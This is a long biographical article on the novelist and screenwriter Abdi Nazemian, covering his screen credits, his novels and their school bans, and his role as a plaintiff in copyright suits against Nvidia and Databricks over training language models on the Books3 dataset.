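# Abdi Nazemian: novelist, screenwriter, film producer and plaintiff in AI copyright suits

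## Who is Abdi Nazemian, and what has he done in film and television?

Abdi Nazemian is an Iranian-born American novelist, screenwriter and film producer. He had been writing for the screen for two decades when, in March 2024, he and other authors sued the chipmaker Nvidia, alleging that it had trained language models on pirated copies of their books. His name comes first on the complaint, so the case appears in AI news as *Nazemian v. NVIDIA*.

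Nazemian was born in Iran in 1976. According to his website (Abdi Nazemian, 2022), he spent his childhood in Tehran, Paris, Toronto and New York, and wherever the family was, he was usually in his bedroom with old movies and books. He went to Choate Rosemary Hall, a boarding school in Connecticut, where he first wanted to be a writer. He then took a bachelor's degree at Columbia University in New York and a Master of Business Administration at the University of California, Los Angeles, and he has made his career in Los Angeles. He holds American and Canadian citizenship.

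### The films he wrote

In American film credits, "story" covers the plot and characters in outline, "screenplay" (or "teleplay", for television) covers the script itself, and "written by" covers both. Nazemian has received all of these credits, according to IMDb's *Abdi Nazemian*, the film database's list of his work up to 2024.

He began with two light television films for the cable channel ABC Family. He has a teleplay credit on *Beautiful Girl* (2003), about a young woman who enters a beauty pageant, and a "written by" credit on *Celeste in the City* (2004), about a small-town woman who starts a new life in New York.

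*The Quiet*, his first film for cinemas, was much darker. An orphaned teenager, apparently deaf, moves in with her godparents and learns what the family is hiding. Nazemian has a writing credit and an associate producer credit, his earliest as a producer. IMDb dates the film to 2005, while his own biographies give 2006 and name Sony Pictures Classics as the distributor.

His next script to reach the screen was *Revolution* (2012), a short film that he also directed and produced. It remains his only directing credit on IMDb. In 2014 he complained publicly that Hollywood films gave a very sad picture of gay culture, and around the same time he published his first novel.

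His next produced script was *Menendez: Blood Brothers* (2017), a Lifetime television film about Lyle and Erik Menendez, who killed their parents in Beverly Hills in 1989. He was also an executive producer on the film. He returned to true crime in 2021 with *The Good Father: The Martin MacNeill Story*, about a Utah doctor convicted of murdering his wife.

*The Artist's Wife* came between those two. IMDb lists it as a 2019 film, and Strand Releasing distributed it in 2020. Lena Olin plays the wife of a celebrated painter (Bruce Dern) whose mind is failing. Nazemian has a screenplay credit and a full producer credit, and the director, Tom Dolby, also worked on the script.

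These titles help explain the number of produced films given in his biographies, which is otherwise hard to check. The biography on the book site Bookreporter in 2017 lists four, while the 2022 version on his website lists six but names only three. The two additional films are *The Artist's Wife* and *The Good Father*. *Revolution* is a short and isn't counted. A seventh film, the television movie *Two Scoops of Italy*, followed in 2024. AllMovie's *Abdi Nazemian* lists him as its writer, but IMDb credits him only with the story.

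Nazemian also writes in his biographies that he is proud to have written lines for "Carmela Soprano, The Nanny, and The Girl With The Most Cake". He is jokingly referring to Edie Falco, who is in *The Quiet*; Fran Drescher, who is in *Beautiful Girl*; and the singer Courtney Love, who plays the brothers' mother in *Menendez*.

### Water's End Productions and the *Call Me by Your Name* credit

Dolby, a novelist and director, also founded Water's End Productions. Nazemian's biographies from 2017 and 2022 both describe him as the company's head of development. A head of development looks for scripts and books worth filming, works on drafts with the writers, and advises the company on which projects to back.

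That job brought him producing credits on films he did not write. On a feature film, people credited simply as "producer" carry the project from script to release. An executive producer has usually contributed something more limited, often money, the rights to a book, or help in getting the film financed. A co-executive producer ranks just below an executive producer, and an associate producer takes on tasks that a producer has delegated. These titles are a rough guide at best, because people also bargain over them, and none of them shows what a given person did from day to day.

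Abdi Nazemian's own biography describes him as "an executive producer or associate producer on numerous films" and names five, without specifying which role he had on each. IMDb lists the two roles separately, and the table gives its credits for the films he helped to produce but did not write.

| Film | Year on IMDb | Nazemian's credit |
|---|---|---|
| *Call Me by Your Name* | 2017 | Associate producer |
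| *The House of Tomorrow* | 2017 | Co-executive producer |
| *Scotty and the Secret History of Hollywood* | 2017 | Co-executive producer |
| *It Happened in L.A.* | 2017 | Executive producer |
| *The Price* | 2017 | Executive producer |
| *Little Woods* | 2018 | Executive producer |
| *Reunion* | 2020 | Executive producer |
| *Sid Is Dead* | 2023 | Producer |

The best known of these is *Call Me by Your Name*, Luca Guadagnino's film of the novel by André Aciman. It is set in northern Italy in the summer of 1983, where 17-year-old Elio falls in love with Oliver, a graduate student who has come to assist Elio's father. James Ivory won the Academy Award for best adapted screenplay for the film. Water's End Productions says that it and Dolby were the film's first outside investors, four years before its release.

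IMDb's full credits list Nazemian as one of the film's four associate producers. Seven people have the "produced by" credit, and eight, including Dolby, are executive producers. AllMovie and the summary at the top of Nazemian's own IMDb page list him simply as "Producer", which can suggest a more senior role.

IMDb's listings come partly from users, so they are weaker evidence than the credits on the film itself, but the other evidence agrees with them. Sony Pictures Classics' *Call Me By Your Name Release Plan*, the distributor's page for the film, profiles the same seven producers, and Nazemian is not among them. His own biography does not list a higher credit either. Calling him "producer of *Call Me by Your Name*" without the qualifier overstates his part.

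IMDb and AllMovie both credit Nazemian as executive producer of *Little Woods*, Nia DaCosta's drama about two sisters short of money in North Dakota. He is credited as co-executive producer on *The House of Tomorrow*, a comedy about a sheltered boy who discovers punk rock, and on *Scotty and the Secret History of Hollywood*, a documentary about Scotty Bowers, who claimed to have arranged sexual encounters for film stars. Co-executive producer is neither of the two titles given in his biography, but the difference is small and probably comes from fitting a list into one sentence.

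### Television series, 2019 to 2026

From 2019 Nazemian also worked on network dramas. American network dramas are planned by a group of writers whose job titles show their rank. A newcomer usually starts as a staff writer, then becomes a story editor, then an executive story editor, and then moves up through the producer titles. From his second series on, Nazemian's credits follow this order closely.

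He started on NBC's *The Village* (2019), about the residents of a New York apartment building. IMDb credits him with writing one episode and lists no staff title. He was a story editor on Fox's *Almost Family* (2019–2020), in which a woman learns that her father, a fertility doctor, used his own sperm to conceive dozens of his patients' children. He was then an executive story editor on NBC's *Ordinary Joe* (2021–2022), which follows one man through three versions of his life. IMDb lists him on twelve episodes of each of the last two series, but that includes every episode on which he has any credit, so he will have written far fewer than twelve scripts for either.

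His most recent series is *It's Not Like That*, a 2026 family drama on which he rose to producer. Scott Foley plays a widowed minister with three children, and Erinn Hayes plays a newly divorced mother who was his late wife's best friend. Its creators, Ian Deitchman and Kristin Robinson, had also worked on *Ordinary Joe*. Nazemian wrote the third and fourth of its eight episodes, "Transition Townhomes" and "The Space I Keep For You", and Peter Sollett directed both.

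The series ran from January to March 2026 on Wonder Project, a subscription channel within Amazon's Prime Video. All eight episodes went to ordinary Prime Video subscribers on 15 May, a date announced in TVLine's *It's Not Like That*. Amazon cancelled the series on 7 July. Joest (2026) noted in *A New Amazon Prime Series Just Got Canceled* that it had reached the service's top ten.

None of the screen credits described here, from 2003 to 2026, is for an adaptation of one of his own novels.

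## What are his novels about, and how have they been received?

Nazemian turned to novels after years of writing scripts about Iranians that no one would film. In *Need to Know*, a June 2015 interview with the LGBTQ magazine *Out*, he said that people liked the scripts but that they weren't made largely because Iranian characters are hard to cast. He has since published seven novels, the first for adults and the other six for teenagers. All but one have a gay Iranian or Iranian American among the main characters.

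| Novel | Year | Publisher | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Walk-In Closet* | 2014 | Curtis Brown Unlimited | Iranian Los Angeles |
| *The Authentics* | 2017 | Balzer + Bray | Los Angeles |
| *Like a Love Story* | 2019 | Balzer + Bray | New York, 1989 |
| *The Chandler Legacies* | 2022 | Balzer + Bray | An elite boarding school |
| *Only This Beautiful Moment* | 2023 | Balzer + Bray | Los Angeles and Tehran in 1939, 1978 and 2019 |
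| *Desert Echoes* | 2024 | HarperCollins | California, including the desert at Joshua Tree |
| *Exquisite Things* | 2025 | HarperCollins | Mainly London and Boston, from 1895 to the present |

Balzer + Bray is an imprint of HarperCollins, so one company has published all his books for teenagers in the United States.

### *The Walk-In Closet* and *The Authentics*

Nazemian's first novel, *The Walk-In Closet*, is a comedy narrated by a woman about to turn 30 who has pretended since high school to be her gay best friend's girlfriend. His glamorous Iranian family in Los Angeles treats her as an honorary member. Nazemian told Out that he wanted a narrator from outside the community who was enamoured of customs an insider would take for granted. Writing as her made him appreciate his own culture again. The title plays on her position, since she has walked into her friend's closet and, after years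 there, behaves like anyone else who is hiding part of themselves.

He called the book a loving satire. It satirizes how Iranian families in America had, as he saw it, rebuilt the Iran of the 1970s in their homes, including its attitudes to gay people. He said the plot isn't his own family's story, though some of the feelings in it are extreme versions of his. Asked about influences, he named James Baldwin, whom he worships but doesn't think he resembles, and Amy Tan, for how she brings her own culture to life on the page.

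He also hoped the book would get immigrant communities talking about gay people, and at least once it did. An older Iranian woman invited him to her house to meet some friends, and a large group of people from her generation was waiting for him. He said some of their questions were hard to hear, but they were engaging with him. He had also been told that this was the first Iranian novel to deal with a gay Iranian character in any depth. That is doubtful if novels by Iranian Americans count, as his own does, because Sara Farizan's *If You Could Be Mine*, about two girls in love in Tehran, came out in 2013.

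Sources disagree on whether *The Walk-In Closet* appeared in 2014 or 2015. It must have been out by 2014, because Barnes & Noble's page for the novel lists a win in the gay and lesbian category of that year's International Book Awards. The later date probably comes from its best-known prize, the LGBT Debut award, which it won on 1 June 2015 at the 27th Lambda Literary Awards, the main American prizes for LGBTQ writing. Lambda Literary (2015) lists eight finalists in that category.

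*The Authentics* was his first young adult novel. Daria, an Iranian American girl in Los Angeles, is proud of her heritage and looks down on the classmates she calls the Nose Jobs. She and her friends name themselves the Authentics. While researching a school project, she discovers a secret about her origins and becomes less sure what makes a person authentic.

### *Like a Love Story*

Nazemian's third novel, the one named in the AI lawsuits, is his best known. It is set in New York in 1989, when AIDS was killing thousands of people in the city and had no effective treatment. Three high school seniors narrate in turn. Reza, born in Tehran, has just arrived from Toronto to live with his mother, a new stepfather and a stepbrother. He knows he is gay, but he has learned about gay men mostly from pictures of them dying, and he believes that acting on his desires will kill him. Art, a photographer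 obsessed with Madonna, is the only openly gay student at their private school. Judy, Art's best friend, designs clothes.

Reza is drawn to Art but starts dating Judy, which hurts all three of them. Judy's uncle Stephen, the book's central adult, is dying of AIDS and belongs to ACT UP, the protest group that fought for faster drug trials and against official neglect. He teaches the teenagers the gay history their school leaves out, and they join the protests.

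In Time magazine's entry on *Like a Love Story*, Maunz noted that Nazemian drew on his own experience as an immigrant teenager coming to terms with who he was. Reza's route from Tehran through Toronto to New York is close to Nazemian's own. But Nazemian, born in 1976, is about four years younger than Reza and was barely a teenager during the events he describes.

Nazemian told the journalist Ericka McIntyre that when people talk about history repeating itself, they mean the worst of it, and that he wanted *Like a Love Story* to give readers a guide to repeating the best. The interview, McIntyre's *Abdi Nazemian's Like a Love Story* (2020), appeared during the first year of the Covid pandemic. He saw "massive differences" between Covid and AIDS, but he thought that in both cases the American government had failed to protect people or had not cared to. He suggested that this might be one reason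 readers were turning to the novel, but he also credited a national school book club that had chosen it.

The Panorama Project, which used library waiting-list data to find books in short supply, put the novel on its Hawaii list in the first quarter of 2020 and its Midwest list in the second.

Reviewers liked *Like a Love Story*. BookPage (2019) gave it a starred review, and Quill and Quire, a Canadian book trade magazine, called it an important addition to queer fiction for teenagers. CM Reviews found it charming and sometimes very funny. The main complaint came from Kirkus Reviews (2019), which found the ending abrupt but still called the book "a truly lovely romance to cherish".

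Reviewers differed slightly over how much the book teaches. The Kirkus reviewer admired how Nazemian includes facts, such as the shortage of clinical trials for women and people of colour, without lecturing. Lambda Literary's *‘Like a Love Story’ by Abdi Nazemian* treats the history lesson as equal in importance to the romance. Maunz also recommended the book as a history lesson for teenagers of any sexual orientation. Nazemian wrote it partly to pass that history on.

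In January 2020 the novel was named a Stonewall Honor Book, a runner-up distinction in the Mike Morgan and Larry Romans category of the Stonewall Book Awards, which is for children's and young adult books. A committee of the American Library Association (ALA) chooses the books, and the ALA's announcement, *“When Aidan Became a Brother” and “The Black Flamingo” win 2020 Stonewall* (2020), lists two winners and three Honor Books. In 2021 Time included the novel in its 100 Best YA Books of All Time, a list the magazine drew up with a panel of YA authors.

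### *Only This Beautiful Moment* and the novels around it

*The Chandler Legacies* is set at a boarding school, and Nazemian went to one himself. Five students at the fictional Chandler join a select writing group whose teacher tells them to write the truth. One of them, Ramin, has left Iran because it is dangerous to be gay there, but older boys in his dormitory brutally haze him. The five have to decide whether writing about abuse at the school is enough to change it.

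*Only This Beautiful Moment*, published the following year, spans 80 years and interweaves the stories of a grandfather, father and son, each in his youth.

UQP, the Australian publisher, presents *Only This Beautiful Moment* as the story of three generations of boys in one family. The earliest part is set in 1939. Bobby, whose ambitious mother has pushed him towards a film career, wins a contract with MGM and finds out how the studio treats the people it makes famous. In 1978 his son Saeed is an engineering student in Tehran. Saeed's parents discover he has joined the movement against the Shah and send him to safety in America, a country he despises, to live with a grandmother he had never heard of. In 2019 Saeed is a distant father in Los Angeles, and his son, Moud, is openly gay. When they learn that Moud's grandfather is dying, the two fly to Tehran, where Moud begins to find out what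 his family has kept from him.

Each of the three moves between the same two cities and knows little about what the previous generation went through. The plot depends on this silence between fathers and sons, and the reader works out the family history before Moud does. The novel also draws on subjects Nazemian had discussed for years. He grew up on old films, and here he writes about the studio that made many of them. His family left Iran around the time of the revolution, when he was two. In 2015 he told Out magazine that Iran was vibrant and cosmopolitan, nothing like the country in the news. Part of the novel is about gay life there, where the law allows the death penalty for sex between men.

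*Only This Beautiful Moment* is his most honoured novel. On 22 January 2024 it won the Stonewall award, for which *Like a Love Story* had been a runner-up. The prize goes to one children's book and one young adult book, and it won as the young adult book. In the ALA's announcement, *‘Cross My Heart and Never Lie’ and ‘Only This Beautiful Moment’ win* (2024), the committee praised its picture of queer communities that manage to flourish in very different times and places.

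On 11 June 2024 it also won the LGBTQ+ Young Adult category at the 36th Lambda Literary Awards. This was Nazemian's second Lambda award, nine years after he won for his adult debut. According to Lambda Literary's *Congratulations 2024 Lammy Award Winners* (2024), a panel of 80 literary professionals chose the year's winners from more than 1,300 submissions across all categories.

*Desert Echoes* followed in September 2024. Kam, who is 15, goes to Joshua Tree with his boyfriend, Ash, and comes back alone. Two years later he returns to the desert on a school trip and tries to find out what happened. The book is about grief and how well Kam knew Ash, and it contains much less public history than the novels before and after it.

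### School removals and *Exquisite Things*

On 28 January 2025 *Like a Love Story* became the 16th book that Utah has removed from all its public schools. The Salt Lake Tribune's *Utah bans a 16th book from public schools* (2025) explained that, under a state law in force since July 2024, every public school must remove a book if three districts, or two districts and five charter schools, judge it to be "objective sensitive material". The term means material that is pornographic or otherwise indecent as defined by Utah law. Davis, Jordan and Washington County, three of the state's 41 districts at the time, reached that decision about Nazemian's novel.

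The law covers school copies. The state board of education also recommended that students not bring listed books onto school grounds, even for personal reading, but a spokesperson told the Tribune that schools could choose whether to follow this advice.

The novel was still on the list on 17 April 2026, when Toni Morrison's *The Bluest Eye* and three other books brought the total to 32, according to KUER's *Utah's school book ban list passes 30 titles* (2026). The novelists Ellen Hopkins and Elana K. Arnold, the estate of Kurt Vonnegut and two unnamed students are suing the state on free speech grounds. KUER does not name Nazemian as a plaintiff.

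Utah's ban is the best documented, but Nazemian has written that districts in Florida, Texas and Virginia have also banned the book. Is It Banned, a tracker run by a bookshop, lists districts in Florida, Iowa, South Carolina and Tennessee in 2024 and 2025. The tracker describes the novel as "banned or challenged", so some of those entries may be complaints or temporary removals.

Nazemian has responded to the bans in two essays. In *Abdi Nazemian on being congratulated when Like a Love Story was banned*, he describes how odd it is to hear "Congratulations" whenever he mentions the bans. People assume that a ban is good publicity, but he found it heartbreaking because it reminded him of the homophobia he grew up with. He adds that every banned author he has spoken to has seen sales fall sharply. This evidence is anecdotal, but it counts against the idea that bans always increase sales. He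 would rather people applauded the teachers who keep such books on their courses and the teenagers who organise against the bans.

The other essay, *They Don't Want Us to Have a History*, came out during Banned Books Week in October 2025. Its title is a line from *Like a Love Story*, in which a character predicts that schools will never teach gay history. For a few years the prediction looked wrong, because high schools taught the novel. Nazemian counts talking to those students among the most moving honours of his life. Those visits have since become much rarer, and he blames a climate of fear. Some decline would be normal for a book that was six years old by then, but a school that has had to remove a novel is very unlikely to invite its author to discuss it.

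He believes the real reason for the bans is that the book might lead teenagers to ask about similar moments in gay history and to learn from ACT UP how to fight back. Utah's law bases removals on sexual content, and the list as a whole fits that reason better than his. Six of the 32 titles are fantasy romances by Sarah J. Maas, mostly about straight couples. But "indecent" leaves room for judgement, and a district that disapproves of gay characters could easily apply the word more strictly to books that include them. His explanation may still be right about particular districts, or about removals outside Utah.

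He objects to the bans because of what he thinks stories do for young people. "Stories saved me and shaped me when I was a young queer immigrant," he says on the website of The Author Village, which arranges author visits. In the essay on being congratulated, he argues that young people who can see themselves and their history in stories won't be afraid to keep living. He admits that he did not always live up to his values in responding to the bans. At first he argued with people who attacked him online, and he felt himself turning back into the scared, angry teenager he had been. He decided it would be better to respond in a novel.

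That novel was *Exquisite Things*, published in September 2025. Shahriar is 17 and living in London in 1895, the year Oscar Wilde went to prison for gross indecency. His father disowns him after discovering him with a male classmate. He rescues pages of the original manuscript of *The Picture of Dorian Gray* from a fire, and the pages grant his wish for immortality. In Boston in 1920 he meets Oliver, a pianist and wrestler who hopes to go to Harvard, and Oliver becomes immortal too. They find each other again in London in the 1980s, where Shahriar lives with Lily, a transgender woman who acts as a mother to him and draws both boys into activism.

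Nazemian uses the burning manuscript to argue that censors who try to destroy a story only make it stronger. He points out that *Dorian Gray* was censored and is now a classic. An editor cut passages before the story first appeared in a magazine in 1890, and the bookseller W. H. Smith then took that issue off its stalls.

Publishers Weekly's review of *Exquisite Things* (2025) is the most critical of these. The reviewer found the jumps in time occasionally confusing and the period dialogue somewhat overwrought, but admired the love story and Nazemian's melancholy account of the couple's uneven progress towards equality and self-acceptance.

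## How did one of his novels lead to suits against Nvidia and Databricks?

According to Nazemian's lawyers, *Like a Love Story* was one of about 196,640 books in Books3, a dataset that an independent developer had copied from a pirate library. Nvidia and a smaller company, MosaicML, had published details of how they trained their language models, and the lawyers traced both companies' training data to Books3. On 8 March 2024 Nazemian and two other novelists, Brian Keene and Stewart O'Nan, sued Nvidia in federal court in San Francisco. The same day they filed a separate suit against MosaicML and its owner, the software company Databricks.

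### Class actions and named plaintiffs

Both suits are proposed class actions, in which one or a few named plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone who has the same claim. The facts of the named plaintiffs' own cases have to support the claim, and these plaintiffs can expect to hand over documents and answer the other side's questions under oath. The other people covered, called absent class members, take no part in running the case but can share in any recovery.

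A judge must certify a class under Rule 23 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure before a suit can proceed as a class action. The judge considers whether the group is too large for everyone to sue together, whether its members' claims raise common questions, whether the named plaintiffs' claims are typical, and whether those plaintiffs and their lawyers would represent everyone fairly. If the class wants money, the common questions must also outweigh the individual ones, and a class action must be a better way to settle the dispute than separate suits. Saveri and colleagues' *Complaint* (2024), which opened the Nvidia case, estimated that the class had at least thousands of members and argued that Nvidia had harmed them all in the same way.

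Being listed first in that complaint gives Nazemian no special legal role. All three novelists asked to represent the class, and O'Nan is listed first in the Databricks suit.

### From the model cards to the novel

The lawyers worked from public documents, starting with Nvidia's descriptions of its own models. They cited no record of Nvidia copying *Like a Love Story* in particular.

Nvidia released the NeMo Megatron language models in September 2022 and posted them on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and datasets. Each model has a "model card", a page describing the model and how its developer made it. On the card for the smallest, *NeMo Megatron-GPT 1.3B*, Nvidia wrote that it had trained the model on "The Piles" dataset from EleutherAI, meaning The Pile. The lawyers found the same information on the other models' cards. This step is the best documented because the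 evidence comes from the defendant, and Nvidia later confirmed in court that it had used The Pile.

EleutherAI, a research group, assembled The Pile in 2020 to give developers a large public collection of text for training. *The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021) lists the collection's 22 components, including Books3, which is about 108 gigabytes, or 12% of the total. The researchers included Books3 because books help a model learn to handle long passages and tell coherent stories. They also gave it extra weight, so one full pass through The Pile goes through Books3 one and a half times. EleutherAI's *Datasheet for the Pile* (Biderman, Bicheno and Gao, 2022) confirms that The Pile contains all of Books3.

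Gao and colleagues traced Books3 to a copy of Bibliotik, a members-only file-sharing site, and acknowledged that whoever hosted the data online had no authorisation from its owners. Nazemian's lawyers call Bibliotik a shadow library, meaning a website that distributes copyrighted books without permission. According to the complaint, Shawn Presser, the developer who made Books3, has said publicly that it represents "all of Bibliotik". Biderman and colleagues counted 196,640 documents in Books3 and described them as almost entirely copyrighted, but said that some details of how the books were collected and processed had never been made public. Books3 was available on Hugging Face until October 2023, when a notice citing reported copyright infringement replaced it.

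The lawyers listed the plaintiffs' registered books in an exhibit and wrote that these were in the Books3 dataset, without citing a document as evidence. But anyone with a copy of Books3 can search it for a title, so a false statement would have been easy to expose.

The last step is to infer that if Nvidia used The Pile, The Pile contained all of Books3, and Books3 contained *Like a Love Story*, then Nvidia must have copied the novel. The inference holds if Nvidia used all of The Pile, but it may not have. EleutherAI published code for building versions without particular components, and Biderman and colleagues suggested that anyone with legal concerns do this. EleutherAI also set aside 0.2% of the data for testing, so there was a small chance that any given book was never used for training.

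Neither possibility helps Nvidia much. The model card mentions no exclusions, so the simplest reading is that the company used the whole dataset. And a developer who downloads a dataset copies every book in it, including any never used for training.

*Nvidia Sued By Authors For Training AI With Copyrighted Works*, an early Silicon UK report, says the plaintiffs claimed that Nvidia's model cards name Books3. The cards name only The Pile, and the connection to Books3 comes from EleutherAI.

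### The claim, the class and the damages

The original complaint made a single claim, direct copyright infringement, alleging that Nvidia itself copied protected works without permission. The claim rests on training, not on the models' output, according to *Book authors sue NVIDIA for alleged AI copyright infringement (Complaint)* (2024) on ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a blog that tracks these cases. The plaintiffs therefore didn't have to show that NeMo Megatron had ever repeated a line of their books. The blog counted 19 copyright suits against AI companies in the United States by then, six involving Joseph Saveri's firm.

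*Familiar Copyright Allegations Made Against NVIDIA* (2024), by the law firm Akin, notes that Saveri's firm had already filed nearly identical complaints about Books3 against other companies, and that judges had dismissed the legal theories other than direct infringement in those cases. That experience probably explains why the lawyers began the Nvidia case with a direct infringement claim alone.

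The class they proposed is much broader than the claim. It covers everyone living or based in the United States who owns a US copyright in any work used to train NeMo Megatron since 8 March 2021, three years before the filing. The Pile also contains web pages, scientific papers and computer code, much of it under copyright, so the definition includes many people who aren't novelists. Elsewhere in the complaint, the lawyers describe the class members as authors with registered copyrights in books, a much smaller group.

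The lawyers asked for damages for the class, without naming a sum, as well as legal fees, interest, and the destruction or other disposal of the copies Nvidia had made. They also wanted Nvidia to pay for notifying class members.

Under the U.S. Code's *17 U.S.C. § 504. Remedies for infringement*, a copyright owner can choose "statutory damages" instead of proving their losses or the infringer's profits. The court awards what it considers just, between $750 and $30,000 for each work. If the owner proves the infringement was wilful, the maximum rises to $150,000. If the infringer proves it had no reason to know it was infringing, the minimum can fall to $200.

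If Nvidia lost, statutory damages for *Like a Love Story* would be between $750 and $30,000, assuming that the novel's copyright was registered early enough to qualify and that neither side proved the infringement was wilful or innocent. Proof of wilful infringement could raise the award to $150,000. Damages are set per work, so there would still be one award for the novel if Nvidia had copied it five times during training.

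An award near the minimum wouldn't come close to paying for a federal lawsuit, which is the practical reason for suing as a class. If all 196,640 books in Books3 qualified, the ordinary minimum would come to about $147 million. The real figure would be lower, since many of the books will have foreign owners or lack a timely registration, but Nvidia could still owe far more to a certified class than to three novelists.

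### Nvidia's defence

Claims Journal reported that Nvidia declined to comment on the Sunday after the filing. The company later said in a statement quoted by Silicon UK that it respected the rights of all content creators and believed it had "created NeMo in full compliance with copyright law".

Nvidia filed its formal answer on 24 May 2024. According to TorrentFreak's *NVIDIA Denies Copyright Infringement Claims in Authors' AI Lawsuit* (2024), Nvidia admitted using The Pile but denied making multiple copies of Books3. It rejected the term "shadow library" for Bibliotik and similar sites, and denied that hosting or distributing data from them necessarily breaks copyright law. It also argued the case was unsuitable for a class action.

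Nvidia's lawyers set out the reasoning more fully in the two sides' *Joint Case Management Statement* (2025). They argued that training measures statistical correlations across a vast body of text and stores them in the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Copyright protects an author's particular expression but not facts, ideas or grammar, which Nvidia's lawyers said the authors were trying to control.

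This is a reasonable argument about what a model contains, and the plaintiffs' lawyers overstated their side of it when they wrote in the complaint that the model's parameters come "entirely and uniquely" from protected expression. The Pile also includes court opinions and old books that are in the public domain. But the plaintiffs' claim concerns the copies of whole novels that Nvidia allegedly made to train the model, and a novel doesn't lose its protection because the person copying it only wants the statistics.

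So Nvidia also needs its other argument, fair use, the US defence that permits some unlicensed copying. Courts weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it was copied, and the effect on its market. Nvidia's lawyers cited two appeals court rulings won by companies that had copied entire works. Connectix had copied Sony's software to get at functions that copyright doesn't protect and build a new product, and Google had copied books to make a searchable database. Nvidia's lawyers called training "highly transformative", meaning that it uses the books for a very different purpose from reading.

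The authors' lawyers replied that fair use presupposes good faith, and that a company relying on works taken without permission can't claim it. Nvidia denied acting in bad faith and pointed out that the Supreme Court had more recently doubted whether bad faith matters. Nvidia had the stronger argument on that point, but its two precedents are less similar to this case than they look, since neither Connectix nor Google had started from a pirated copy. EleutherAI's researchers had also claimed fair use for The Pile, partly because their use was non-commercial, a reason Nvidia would find hard to use.

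### The suit against Databricks and MosaicML

Nazemian was a plaintiff in the other suit from the start. Saveri and colleagues' *Complaint* (2024) against Databricks and MosaicML lists him alongside O'Nan and Keene, and again names *Like a Love Story*. The *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order Changing Case Caption* (2025) still lists him as a plaintiff. By then the court had combined the case with a later one brought by the writers Rebecca Makkai and Jason Reynolds, and the parties were asking to rename it *In re Mosaic LLM Litigation*.

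MosaicML released a language model called MPT-7B in May 2023 and published a table of its training data, which included a component called "RedPajama—Books". RedPajama is another public training dataset. According to the complaint, RedPajama's documentation shows that the books component was a copy of Books3, downloaded from Hugging Face. MosaicML listed the same component for a larger model, MPT-30B, in June.

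MosaicML had also named Books3 directly, which Nvidia never did in its model cards. MosaicML said it had further trained a version of MPT-7B, designed for reading and writing stories, on "a filtered fiction subset" of the dataset. The lawyers argued that this model would produce works that compete with the books it was trained on. But a filtered subset leaves some books out, so the description doesn't show that *Like a Love Story* was used to train this model. For that novel, the lawyers still relied on the two general models and on their statement that it was in Books3.

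In this complaint, the lawyers accused MosaicML of direct infringement and Databricks of vicarious infringement, which applies when a company could have controlled someone else's infringement and profited from it. The claim against Databricks looks weaker because Databricks bought MosaicML in July 2023, after both general models had come out, so it had no obvious control over their training. The lawyers alleged that MosaicML kept copying the books after the purchase, but only "on information and belief", a standard phrase for something a plaintiff believes but can't yet prove.

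### What Nazemian and his lawyers have said

Nazemian appears to have said nothing about AI or either suit in interviews or on social media. His lawyers wrote the arguments in the complaints. In both, they describe him briefly and in the same words, as an author who lives in California and owns registered copyrights in several books, including *Like a Love Story*.

The public statements come from Saveri, who said in Joseph Saveri Law Firm's *NVIDIA Accused of Copyright Infringement* that NeMo Megatron endangered the authors' ability to make a career of writing, and that the law must protect them from "unlawful theft and fraud". His statement in the firm's *Databricks, Inc. Accused of Copyright Infringement* is almost the same, with the model's name changed. Neither original complaint includes a claim of theft or fraud. Nvidia has admitted using The Pile but denied infringing anyone's copyright,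 so the firm overstated the admission when it wrote that Nvidia had "admitted" training its models in a way that infringes copyright.

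## How have the cases gone, and why did he try to leave one of them?

Nazemian tried to leave the Nvidia case in October 2025 but changed his mind in January 2026. His lawyers didn't tell the court why he had wanted to leave, but they said he decided to stay because he could have lost any share of a future recovery by leaving. Neither case has reached a final decision. In the Databricks case, a judge will hear arguments on fair use on 18 December 2026. The Nvidia case won't reach that stage until after a hearing in August 2027.

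### The attempted withdrawal

On 18 October 2025 the authors' lawyers asked Judge Jon Tigar for permission to file a new complaint with more claims against Nvidia. In a small part of the same filing, the *Notice of Motion and Motion to Modify Scheduling Order* (2025), they wrote that Nazemian would withdraw and asked for a dismissal without prejudice, which would have left him free to sue again. They also emailed Nvidia's lawyers that day to propose a joint agreement on his exit. The blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, which covered the dispute in December, found it unclear why he wanted to leave.

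He wanted to stop being a named plaintiff without giving up his claim. In a joint statement to the court on 2 December, his lawyers asked that he keep the right to take part as an absent class member if Tigar certified a class. They argued that this wouldn't harm Nvidia.

Nvidia's lawyers replied that he was leaving after twenty months without completing discovery, when the two sides exchange evidence, or giving a deposition, which is sworn testimony before trial. He would therefore avoid questions about authorship, ownership and "chain of title", the series of contracts that shows who owns a copyright now. Those questions matter in any copyright suit because only an owner can sue. Nvidia also had a tactical reason to ask them, because if establishing who owns each book's copyright requires a close look at the contracts, a judge may decide that thousands of authors' claims have too little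 in common for a class action.

Nvidia would agree to let Nazemian go only if the dismissal was with prejudice and he met other conditions, which his lawyers quoted in Saveri and colleagues' *Plaintiffs' Supplemental Brief in Support of Motion for Leave* (2026). He would have to finish answering Nvidia's outstanding requests, hand over all documents about the books he was suing over, produce an agreed set of electronic files, and sit for a four-hour deposition. The requested documents included "loan-out agreements". Many Hollywood writers work through a personal company that lends out their services and can end up owning what they write. Nvidia's request is a natural one to make of a novelist who is also a screenwriter, and it isn't evidence that Nazemian had any such agreement.

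His lawyers had also relied on the wrong rule, Rule 15 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which covers changes to a complaint that judges usually allow. Under it, Tigar could have let Nazemian out by accepting a new complaint without him. But Rule 41(a) governs the dismissal of a party. Once a defendant has answered the complaint, a plaintiff who wants to leave needs either an agreement signed by everyone in the case or a court order on terms the judge considers proper. Such an order is normally without prejudice, but the judge can decide otherwise. When Nvidia raised the point, Nazemian's lawyers conceded it. They said they had expected to reach an agreement with Nvidia, which would have satisfied Rule 41(a).

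On 9 January 2026 they told the court that he would stay. They explained that if he asked Tigar to release him over Nvidia's objection, he risked having his claims dismissed with prejudice, losing even the share an absent class member would get, and still having to provide evidence. That was a good reason to stay, because on Nvidia's terms he would have done much of a plaintiff's work with no chance of being paid. Tigar might have imposed milder terms, but he never had to decide.

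The lawyers put Nazemian back into the proposed complaint. At the end of November 2026, *Nvidia Accused of Seeding Pirated Books via BitTorrent* (Faisal, 2026) still named him among the authors suing. If he hasn't yet given a deposition, he can expect one before 12 February 2027, the deadline for both sides to finish gathering evidence on the facts.

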